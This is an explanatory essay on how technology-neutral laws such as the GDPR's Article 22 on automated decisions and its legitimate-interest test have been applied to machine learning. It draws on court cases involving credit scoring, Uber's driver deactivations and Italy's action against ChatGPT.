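# How technology-neutral statutes have aged when confronted with machine learning

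## Technology-neutral statutes and the ways they age

A technology-neutral statute defines its duties by conduct, effect or relationship and names no particular technology. A common example is Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) points out that the commission can apply Section 5 to new technologies and business models without fear of overstepping its jurisdiction. The scope of a technology-specific statute depends on a named device, technique or technical feature. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example. Congress wrote it to compensate copyright owners for digital copying when that meant digital tape, and it has brought them nothing for the vast amount of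 copying that later took place over the internet.

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union wrote much of their law on data protection, consumer protection, discrimination and product liability in general terms so that it would outlast any one technology. Machine learning, which builds software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, has tested that approach. How well the general terms hold up depends partly on what lawmakers wanted neutrality to achieve, which they have seldom made clear.

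### Three ideas under one name

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that advocates of neutrality use the term in different senses, and doubted that it is always as desirable as they assume. One sense is equal treatment, meaning that the law should not favour one technology over another that does the same job. The EU's 2002 telecommunications rules were meant to achieve this by putting telephone, cable and mobile networks, which had each had their own rulebook, under a single test.

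Technology neutrality can also mean regulating effects instead of means. The law specifies a result, such as a maximum level of pollution or radio interference, and lets the firm choose the method. Maxwell and Bourreau think such performance standards generally promote innovation, but they list drawbacks. A small company may have to guess how to achieve a required output, whereas it would know what to do if told to install a certain part. The regulator must also spend more on checking compliance.

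The remaining sense of technology neutrality is drafting laws to last. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) regarded neutrality as most relevant in this sense, as a legislative technique. He argued that a law should be abstract enough from particular technologies to last, as long as people can still tell what it requires of them. To manage the tension between these aims, he proposed several layers of legislation, open-ended wording, and a mix of abstract and concrete rules that lawmakers evaluate periodically.

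The three ideas can conflict. Bennett Moses notes that equal treatment sometimes requires technology-specific words. Because junk faxes and junk emails impose different costs, a law that restricts faxes more tightly may be fairer. Two Canadian copyright cases that Craig (2016) discusses in *Technological Neutrality* show how much depends on which reading a court adopts. In *Bell Canada*, the Supreme Court considered the law's effect on a new technology. It refused to judge the fairness of streamed song previews by their total number, because that measure would have disadvantaged digital services. In a 2015 case, the same court extended the old words to a new technology, holding that the incidental digital copies broadcasters make to air a programme were reproductions like any other. Craig warns that this sort of "technology blindness" can treat old and new technologies very unequally.

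The distinction between technology-neutral and technology-specific laws is also easy to confuse with the one between rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, with a number or a list, while a standard such as "unfair" or "defective" leaves someone to judge each case. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, treats the two distinctions as parallel, with neutral laws as standards and specific laws as rules. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, rightly keep them apart. A requirement that every car stop within a set distance is a rule, though it names no braking technology. A requirement that chatbots carry filters that secure fairness, their hypothetical, would be a standard even though it names a technology. They do expect specific laws to be rules more often, since lawmakers who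 name a technology usually want something easy to administer. A number can therefore become outdated even in a law that names no technology.

### Why general words still date

Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of legal problem that can follow a new technology. The technology may need its own law. It may be unclear how existing law applies. Existing rules may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may no longer be justified because the facts behind it have changed.

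She uses an imaginary road safety law to test whether general drafting can prevent much of this. Suppose the law first requires anti-lock brakes on all vehicles. That excludes other brakes that work as well, so the drafter instead sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road. This treats all existing brakes fairly but excludes a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Requiring cars to avoid harmful collisions would allow that car, but some further invention would fall outside the rule. Only a law telling everyone to act so as to preserve human life would cover everything, and it would not lead any manufacturer to build a safer car. Each more general version lasts longer but has less practical effect. She thinks a few goals can be stated this generally and still have practical effect, including limits on the accumulation of market power.

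Uncertainty is even harder to draft against. A legislator in 1800 had no reason to suspect that the word "mother" could become ambiguous, as it did when in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to carry another's genetic child.

Her advice is to draft laws as generally as possible while keeping them workable, and then to rely on institutions. Agencies can revise details faster than legislatures, courts can interpret statutes in light of their purposes, and law reform bodies can check which rules depend on a fact that a new technology has made untrue. In *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, Almada goes further and treats this reliance on others as common to the various meanings of neutrality, since lawmakers always leave someone else to decide whether and how technical details matter.

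One of these supports has since weakened in the United States. Bennett Moses relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Congress can still expressly delegate to an agency the power to fill in or update a law's details, but an agency that reads old general words in a new way can no longer count on the courts to defer.

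Birnhack argues that drafters who name no technology still have one in mind, and that their assumptions about it remain in the text. He looked for these assumptions in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the current General Data Protection Regulation. The directive was more neutral than one might expect of a text from the early 1990s with roots in the laws of the 1970s. Even so, its drafters had pictured a linear process in which an organisation collects personal data, stores it in a database, uses it, and passes it to another organisation, with someone responsible at each stage. He concludes that purely neutral legislation is to a great extent a myth. A statute is likely to come under strain where a new technology departs from what its drafters pictured, so his method can help identify those points.

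A statute's wording can also matter more than the technology its drafters had in mind. The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers businesses that deal in video cassettes "or similar audio visual material". In 2012 a federal court relied on that phrase to apply the act to online video. Birnhack takes such cases as evidence that courts can apply old technological definitions to newer technologies, within limits.

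Congress explicitly wrote the US Copyright Act of 1976 to cover future technologies, protecting original works fixed in any tangible medium "now known or later developed". Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, granted that such wording seemed to keep the law from becoming obsolete, but found the law often too general for the technologies it covered. He proposed a new act with a broad right to exploit a work economically across listed categories of technology. An agency would decide whether a new technology was similar enough to a listed category, and most people who infringed through new technologies would pay for a compulsory licence instead of facing an injunction.

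A published reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the diagnosis but disputes the cause and the remedy. It argues that some of the errors arose because judges did not keep to neutrality, that others come with case-by-case adjudication under any statute, and that administrators would face the same hard comparisons courts already struggle with. Its alternative needs no new act, because a judge could order a compulsory licence where finding no liability would leave a real harm uncorrected and an injunction would needlessly stifle innovation. The exchange is useful well beyond copyright, because a law that seems to have aged badly may have been well written but poorly applied.

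### What machine learning adds

Most of this theory is older than the current generation of AI systems. A programmer writes the rules of conventional software, whereas a machine learning developer gathers examples, chooses a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers (parameters), and runs a procedure that changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. A task-specific system, such as a credit scorer, usually learns from past cases with known outcomes, and the developer tests it on other such cases held back from training. Developers train a general-purpose model for no particular use, on an enormous body of text or other data, for instance by having it predict missing words. Other firms then adapt it with further training ("fine-tuning") or instruct it to do work that its developer may never have considered.

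Machine learning systems strain older law in several ways. Nobody wrote the decision rule, so a court that asks for the policy behind a refusal may get a list of parameters. Much of the law depends on what a defendant intended or could have foreseen, but a system can behave in ways that nobody chose; Wang and colleagues call foreseeability "a bedrock limitation to legal liability". Some statutes entitle people to reasons, which are hard to state when a very large number of parameters contribute to each output. Many firms contribute to the result, including data suppliers, the model's developer, the company that fine-tunes it and the business that uses it, and each can blame another. Systems also change after sale. Wang and colleagues write that once a second company has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate which company is responsible for which behaviour.

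### Whether to write new law

Legal scholars draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of foreseeing technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures should do very little. He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT. He thinks the resulting statutes predictably turn out badly because organised incumbents shape them, legislators lack the scattered, local knowledge needed to get the details right, and procedural burdens discourage agencies from updating their rules. He adds that the general law of fraud, contract and injury remains available, and that judges can extend it case by case. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), similarly holds that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such.

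Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, apply the argument to a chatbot that defames someone. They argue that courts can apply defamation law to a model's output because the law has never required that a person composed the words, only that the defendant culpably released a false and damaging statement. Some object that models are opaque, but they respond that courts have long handled cases involving industrial machinery and medicines by adjusting the burden of proof where proof is unusually hard. If legislatures must act, Dickinson and Frazier want the statute to include an expiry date, a start date delayed until the regulator is competent to enforce it, and a compulsory review of results.

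The historical evidence for this position is weaker than its defenders allow. Nineteenth-century American courts held that railway workers had assumed the risks of their jobs, a doctrine that made some sense in 1842. By 1890 air brakes and automatic couplers could prevent many deaths, yet Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of that year's 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. The railways had little reason to pay for them. In 1893 Congress passed a technology-specific act that required safety equipment and removed the assumption-of-risk defence where that equipment was missing. Courts also act only when somebody sues, and someone a model has screened out of a job or loan may never learn of it.

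Technology-specific statutes have also failed. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's legislation on genetically modified crops, which targets recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, obtaining commercially useful traits by a method that the law did not cover and that may carry comparable or greater risks. The railways had no such alternative in 1893. Wang and colleagues would accept technical triggers only as a last resort, where neutral law is impractical, the risk is severe and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Paul Ohm is more supportive of technology-specific law in the field of surveillance.

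Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, agrees with Dickinson that lawmakers cannot predict AI, and therefore wants more regulatory machinery. He scored eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 on fourteen criteria of adaptability. About three quarters of them require collecting some data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires real-time monitoring. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional. In all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision.

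Schrepel would keep principles such as liability and fundamental rights in primary law and move technical thresholds into instruments that officials can change quickly. He would also have regulators monitor systems continuously, let national authorities and civil society trigger reviews, and coordinate changes across related laws. His scores describe what the texts provide for, not how often or how well the EU revises its laws in practice. A legislature can always amend a statute that has no review clause.

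Dickinson and Schrepel disagree about who should do the updating. Part of their dispute is factual, since courts and agencies have already had to apply many old statutes to machine learning.

### Six things that can happen to an old provision

Suppose a legislature passed a School Admissions Act in 1985 whose only requirement was that schools explain each rejection to the applicant's family in writing. The act names no technology, and its drafters pictured teachers around a table with a pile of forms.

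| Outcome | Meaning | Under the invented act |
|---|---|---|
| Applied as written | The provision governs facts of the kind its drafters had in mind | Software transcribes handwritten forms, teachers still decide, and the letter gives their reason |
| Stretched | The provision keeps its accepted meaning and reaches facts its drafters did not foresee | A trained model scores and rejects applicants; this is still a rejection by the school, which must write |
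| Reinterpreted | A court or regulator gives the words a new meaning so that they fit | "Your score was too low" used to suffice; a court now reads "why" to mean the details that lowered the score |
| Bypassed | The purpose covers the conduct, but the words, proof requirements or remedies let it through | A vendor ranks the forms and staff never open the lowest; a court finds that the school "rejected" nobody |
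| Amended | The legislature changes or replaces the text | Legislators extend the duty to applications that go unread |
| Unenforced | The provision still covers the conduct, but the responsible agency has stopped applying it | The schools inspectorate announces that it will drop complaints about software scoring |

A provision can age in several of these ways in turn, or in different ways in different courts. Whether it has been stretched or reinterpreted depends on what lawyers previously accepted as its meaning, and they may disagree about that. Calling a provision bypassed involves a judgment about its purpose, which is also open to argument. A school that hired the vendor to avoid writing letters would be in the same position as the seed producers, but a provision can be bypassed without any such motive.

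### The choice of cases

The laws discussed below cover data protection, consumer protection, discrimination and product liability in the United States and the European Union. In each field, a court, agency or legislature has already had to fit general wording to machine learning, through a ruling, an order or a new text. Statutes on robocalls and biometric data, which name a technology, provide a comparison.

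Choosing laws by their disputes skews the sample, because a statute that everyone obeys without argument produces no ruling to study, and neither does one so plainly inapplicable that nobody sues. The cases therefore cannot show how often neutral laws succeed or fail, but they can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about. It is harder to tell whether the drafting caused the outcome, because a determined agency or a well-funded plaintiff can achieve a lot with a poorly worded statute, and good wording does little without either. Statutes can also be vague, badly aimed or pointless where no new technology is involved, as Bennett Moses notes, so machine learning may sometimes get the blame for a defect that was there from the start.

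## The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have serious effects on them. The article names no technique, so it applies equally to a simple points table and a neural network. It applies only when no human is involved, however, and most disputes about it have been over whether a person really took part and which organisation made the decision.

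### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) traces the idea behind the GDPR's rule to France's data protection act of 6 January 1978. The act barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on automated processing that profiled the person. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision.

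Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned this into a general right. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for instance their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. When the European Commission explained its proposal in 1992, it warned that software output looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Yet the article covered only decisions made without human involvement, and much of the later trouble comes from this mismatch between the concern and the text.

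The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, carried forward the rule on automated decisions as Article 22. Legislators added a reference to profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate the person. They also let firms make such decisions with the person's explicit consent.

### What the words require

The GDPR does not define "decision". According to its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, a decision may include a "measure", which suggests that the term covers more than formal rulings.

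Firms most often rely on the word "solely" to stay outside Article 22. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. Having an employee approve every score therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22.

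A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an authority refuses a social benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Working Party thought most targeted advertising would not have such effects.

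A firm may fully automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The firm may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Separate articles require the firm to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

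The phrase "right not to be subject" is also ambiguous. It could create a right that people must invoke, in which case a firm can automate freely until somebody objects. The Working Party instead read it as a prohibition, which means a firm needs one of the three exceptions before it starts.

### The score and the clerk

Suppose a credit agency's model gives a loan applicant a score of 580. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 600, so a clerk sees the score and refuses the loan. On a literal reading, the rule applies to neither organisation. The agency's processing was fully automated, but it only produced a score. The bank refused the loan, but an employee was involved. The bank does not know how the score was calculated, and if the applicant asks the agency, it can reply that it made no decision and so owes her no explanation.

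The Working Party's guidelines would close part of this gap because the clerk's review is a token one. But they would not help the applicant get an explanation from the bank, which has only the number.

German law had accepted something close to the literal reading. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a woman's request for details of her score from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency. Applying the German provision that implemented the 1995 directive, the court found no automated decision where a score only prepared a final decision that a human had yet to make. It also protected the scoring formula as a trade secret.

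The Court of Justice of the EU took a different view in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused credit to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, adding that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

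The Court said yes, where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It took the conditions of Article 22 one at a time:

- "Decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability that someone will repay.
- The calculation is profiling, so it is automated processing.
- The effect is at least similarly significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

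The Court also relied on the rule's purpose. It reasoned that if only the bank's act counted as the decision, the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would be unable to give one, and that the legislature cannot have intended this gap in protection. It confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The provision had been easy to bypass, and the Court reinterpreted it. It gave "decision" a meaning that the German court had refused to give the equivalent word nine years earlier, so the ruling is hard to describe as applying a settled meaning to new facts. The ruling also does not depend on machine learning. It would apply equally to a score from a hand-written formula, because the difficulty came from dividing the work between two companies.

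The burden SCHUFA placed on agencies goes beyond explanations, because an agency whose score counts as a decision needs its own exception. A German statute on scoring might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it met EU requirements, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

The test sets no numerical threshold. In the invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants score below 600. If the bank lends to only two of them, it plainly draws strongly on the score. If it lends to 70 of them after looking at their payslips, the answer is much less clear. An agency may sell the same score to both kinds of bank, so whether it has made a "decision" depends on the conduct of customers it may not be able to observe. Standards usually create this kind of uncertainty. A rule that set a percentage would be easier to apply, but lenders could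 adjust their override rates to fall just within the permitted range.

### What the agency must explain

*SCHUFA* established that a credit agency can owe an explanation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court held that the agency had not told her enough. When the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling, she sued again, and the Viennese court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

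The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula does not satisfy this duty, nor does a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not use either. The Court linked the duty to the safeguards in Article 22, since someone who cannot understand a decision cannot contest it. It suggested that an agency might tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

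That suggestion suits machine learning well. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such "counterfactual explanations" in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. The firm searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would bring the model's score up to the cut-off, and reports that change. The applicant with 580 points might learn that she would have scored 615 without two unpaid phone bills. Nobody has to understand the model's parameters, since the firm only needs to run the model repeatedly on altered data.

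The method has limits, which matter more for large models. Many different changes may be enough to get an applicant approved, and the firm picks which to mention. Which change is "closest" depends on how the firm weighs a change in income against a change in address. A true statement about one alternative may reveal little about the general principles the model applies, which are what the Court asked for. A firm could follow the Court's example and still leave an applicant unaware that her postcode counted against her.

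An agency can no longer refuse to answer by citing trade secrets. It must give any information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court held that national law cannot settle that balance in advance, as an Austrian provision did by generally excluding access where it would endanger a trade secret. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

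### Drivers and the human reviewer

In credit cases, one company passes a score to another. Ride-hailing platforms usually compute the score and act on it themselves, so the dispute there is about the human reviewer. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by Uber and Ola drivers, who had the support of a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Uber had deactivated several accounts for alleged fraud and maintained that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not made clear how well qualified its reviewers were, and nobody had spoken with the drivers. In the parallel case, the court ordered Ola to give drivers information about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles used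 in its automated decisions.

The ruling matters in practice because it affects who has to prove what. A driver cannot see how a firm's review team works, so if a court accepted the firm's unsupported statement about human involvement, the firm could in effect choose whether Article 22 applied.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 under the same rule for automatically deactivating drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by its French counterpart, CNIL. The case began with a 2020 complaint by the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. In a wire report carried by Euronext, Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivation and called the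 fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The fine is less of a test of token review than its size suggests, because the authority found no review at all. The authority addressed the harder case of token review in draft guidance that it put out for consultation in March 2025. It wrote that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

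### Whether human review means anything

Critics object that none of this covers the ordinary case, in which a competent employee with full authority looks at a file and agrees with the machine out of habit. Evidence from Poland gives this objection some support. From 2014, Polish job centres used an automated profile to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The low rate could also mean that the profiles were good, but Panoptykon attributed it to clerks having little time, fearing their supervisors and presuming the system to be objective.

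Laboratory research partly supports this. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a monitoring aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without it did. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He adds that a nominal reviewer may make matters worse by lending legitimacy to a poor system and taking the blame for its mistakes.

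Other results are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a machine or a person, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Call workers, who also had other information about the family, departed from the recommendation more often when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

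So deference depends on the setting. A court or regulator can ask about the conditions that encourage independent judgment, such as time, separate evidence and freedom to disagree, and the Amsterdam court asked about some of them. The reply to the critics is strongest where the score comes from an outside source. Under SCHUFA, the agency can no longer defend itself by pointing to a clerk who handled the last step if that clerk nearly always followed the score.

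SCHUFA is a weaker precedent where one company both produces the score and makes the decision. The case concerned a third party's reliance on someone else's score, so a bank with its own model can still argue that its score is only an internal step towards a human decision. The Court's reasoning about gaps in protection also carries less weight there, because the bank holds all the information and could explain its score if the law required it. If a reviewer genuinely considers the file but is still swayed by a biased score, Article 22 does not apply, and the person affected loses the right to contest the decision under that article. Other parts of the GDPR, including the duties of fairness and accuracy, still apply, but they do not guarantee a second review by a person.

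### Britain replaces the article

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026 and removed the prohibition in principle. A firm may now make significant decisions by machine alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided that it tells people about these decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A restriction close to the old one remains for sensitive data.

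The act also moves "meaningful human involvement" from guidance into the statute, so that a decision without it now counts as solely automated. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, which would allow them to settle the kind of dispute seen in Amsterdam without waiting for a court.

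The reform removes one reason for the bank in the example to employ the clerk, because the bank can refuse the loan automatically if it offers the safeguards. But the safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions, so a bank that would rather not handle appeals still has a reason to add a human reviewer. The act also does not specify whether the agency's score is itself a decision, and the SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit.

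### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own revision of Article 22, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The second change matters because the Working Party had read "necessary" strictly, and a bank can nearly always find an employee to consider a loan. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the prohibition in principle, with limited exceptions, and to clarify the contract rule.

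The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, changed course more than once. Its first draft, from February 2026, left Article 22 unchanged, according to *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The draft of 21 May returned to the Commission's rewrite but restored the words "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that this draft moved the clarification about contracts into a recital and told the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Working Party, to specify criteria for profiling decisions. He considers this a step backwards because it leaves the article's meaning to regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. His criticism has some basis, because courts generally do not review the board's guidelines directly. However, the guidelines are not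 binding, so a firm that disagrees can still make its case in court, whereas a British firm would face regulations with the force of law.

Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. The Irish Presidency had revised the text after an unsuccessful attempt on 7 October, so the May wording is not a reliable guide to the Council's final position on Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, notes that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. A June draft report by its committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position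 in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

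## The GDPR and the training of AI models

Article 22 governs what a firm does with a system's output. The rest of the GDPR applies much earlier, because a company that trains a large language model starts by collecting text, much of it about people. The regulation has no rules specific to training, but its duties fall on anyone who processes personal data. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything one can do with it, including storing and deleting it.

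### What happens to a forum post

Suppose that in 2014 a runner called Anna posted under her own name on her club's public forum that she had had knee surgery and would miss the spring race. Ten years later an AI company's crawler copies the forum along with billions of other pages. The company cleans the text, cuts it into short fragments called tokens, and trains a model to predict the next token. Other firms build products on the model, and their customers ask it questions.

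Copying the post counts as processing personal data, even though Anna published it herself and the company has no interest in her. The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so its basic definitions easily cover web crawling.

Purpose limitation fits AI training less well. An organisation must collect data for a specified purpose and must not reuse it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. The limit on reuse matters most to companies that already hold the data, such as a social network that wants to train on old posts. An AI company that crawls the web collects posts afresh, so it must state its own purpose, and it must inform the people who wrote them unless that would take disproportionate effort. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether customers will use it to write poems or check invoices. This uncertainty fits poorly with the linear picture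 of processing that Birnhack found in the 1995 directive, much of which the GDPR inherited.

The company also needs a lawful basis. Anna has no contract with it, and nobody can ask the writers of billions of pages for consent. Private developers therefore usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against hers.

Anna's knee surgery creates a separate problem, because Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies. One exception is for data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. It may cover Anna's own post, but not a clubmate's post wishing her a good recovery. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that when a firm collects a mixed set of data as a whole, the prohibition applies if even one item is sensitive. ztfr.eu's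 *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) concludes that, on a strict reading, large-scale training would be permanently unlawful.

Personal data must also be accurate, and firms must correct mistakes. A language model produces probable text, so it may make false statements about people. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists early complaints, including one from a Polish security researcher about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented and one that the privacy group noyb filed in Austria in 2024. Another noyb complaint, from 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. Developers can reply that the output is a prediction and that they warn users about errors. In 2024, however, a taskforce of the EU's data protection authorities took the preliminary view that users are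 likely to take the answers as fact and that warnings do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

If Anna asks for erasure, the company can delete her post from its dataset and leave it out of future training. Removing its influence from the existing model is harder, because training on the post changed a very large number of parameters by tiny amounts, and no single parameter stores it. The company could retrain the model without the post, which is very expensive. It could also apply "unlearning" methods, which weaken particular knowledge without guaranteeing its removal, or filter the model's answers. Whether the law requires any of these steps depends on whether the model itself contains her data, which authorities and researchers dispute.

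### The legitimate-interest test on scraped pages

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024, which applies the three-step legitimate-interest test to AI models. A developer must pass all three steps.

The developer's interest must be lawful, precisely stated and not speculative. The board gave a conversational assistant and a fraud detection system as examples. In October 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that a commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' data. Most developers will meet this requirement if they say what they are building.

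The necessity requirement means that the developer must have no less intrusive and equally effective way to achieve its aim. For the running forum, a regulator could ask why the company did not strip out names and phone numbers, skip health forums, or obey the files that site owners use to tell crawlers to stay away. The company can answer that models need huge amounts of varied text and that nobody can check every page. This is a better justification for collecting a lot of text than for keeping the names in it.

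Under the balancing test, Anna's interests must not override the company's, and her reasonable expectations count. In 2014 she could expect a search engine to find her post, but hardly expect the post to help train a chatbot. According to ztfr.eu, people's expectations weigh against the developer in the vast majority of training scenarios. The board listed factors such as whether the data was public, where the developer got it, and whether people know that it is online.

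Safeguards can tip the GDPR's legitimate interests balancing test in the developer's favour. The European Data Protection Board mentioned leaving a reasonable time between collection and training so that people can object, and letting them object without giving reasons. The second safeguard goes further than Article 21, which ordinarily requires grounds relating to the person's own situation and lets the firm refuse if it has compelling reasons. Neither safeguard helps people who do not know that a crawler has collected their posts.

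Because the test is a standard, two developers who scrape the same forum can get different answers. The opinion left out important matters, including sensitive data and whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a firm first collected its data. Under the opinion, an authority may order a developer to delete an unlawfully assembled dataset, or even the model trained on it. If the developer has made the model genuinely anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's later use, and the earlier breach does not affect that use.

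### The Italian case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to the decision that later fined OpenAI, Garante Privacy (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban on conditions, including that OpenAI stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training and rely on consent or legitimate interests instead.

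ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and created a form that let people in the EU refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The Italian regulator obtained these changes within a month, under a law that does not mention AI.

The penalty came much later and did not last. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It objected to the unreported data breach, the inadequate privacy notice, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to run an earlier campaign. On training, it found only that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified any lawful basis before it started processing, so the decision did not establish whether scraping the web passes the three-step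 test.

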